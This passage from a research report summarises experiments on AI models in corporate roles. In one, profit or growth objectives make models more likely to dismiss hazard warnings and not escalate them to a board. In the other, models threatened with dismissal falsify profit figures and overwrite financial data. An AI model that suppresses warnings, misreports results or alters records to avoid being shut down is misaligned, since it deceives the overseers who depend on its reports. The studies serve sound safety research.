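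The profit objective made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warning. The share of trials in which they recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. A third version of the prompt, which stated the costs of both kinds of mistake, had somewhat smaller effects. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 percent of trials with or without the profit objective, so the objective didn't simply distract them, but it did lead them to rate the same events as less severe.

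Part of the effect could have come from the warning against escalating routine matters, so a further 3,240 trials, with four models and nine versions of the objective, left that warning out. The profit objective still raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and telling the models to maximise growth or efficiency raised them by 9.7. An objective about safety alone made almost no difference. Other ordinary business goals therefore seem to have a similar effect to profit.

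The models varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more likely to dismiss a warning, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. It is also unclear how much harm the dismissals would do, because failing to alert the board is a mistake only if the hazard is real, and So's cases were deliberately chosen as ones on which competent reviewers could disagree.

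Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested for a more serious kind of misconduct. They asked four models to calculate a company's results for five years and report them to the board, and ran the test five times with each model. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. The models reported the profitable years correctly in all 20 runs. They reported false profits in 7 runs for the first year of losses, 10 for the second and 14 for the third. In many of these cases they also overwrote the original financial data.

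The prompt warned the models that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal, and made them aware that they might not be fully monitored. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the losses from the effect of the threat. The pressure resembles the surveyed executives' fear for their jobs more than the motive of Stein's manager. Five runs per model are enough to show that these models sometimes falsify accounts under such pressure, but too few to rank the models or to estimate how often they would do it in a real company.
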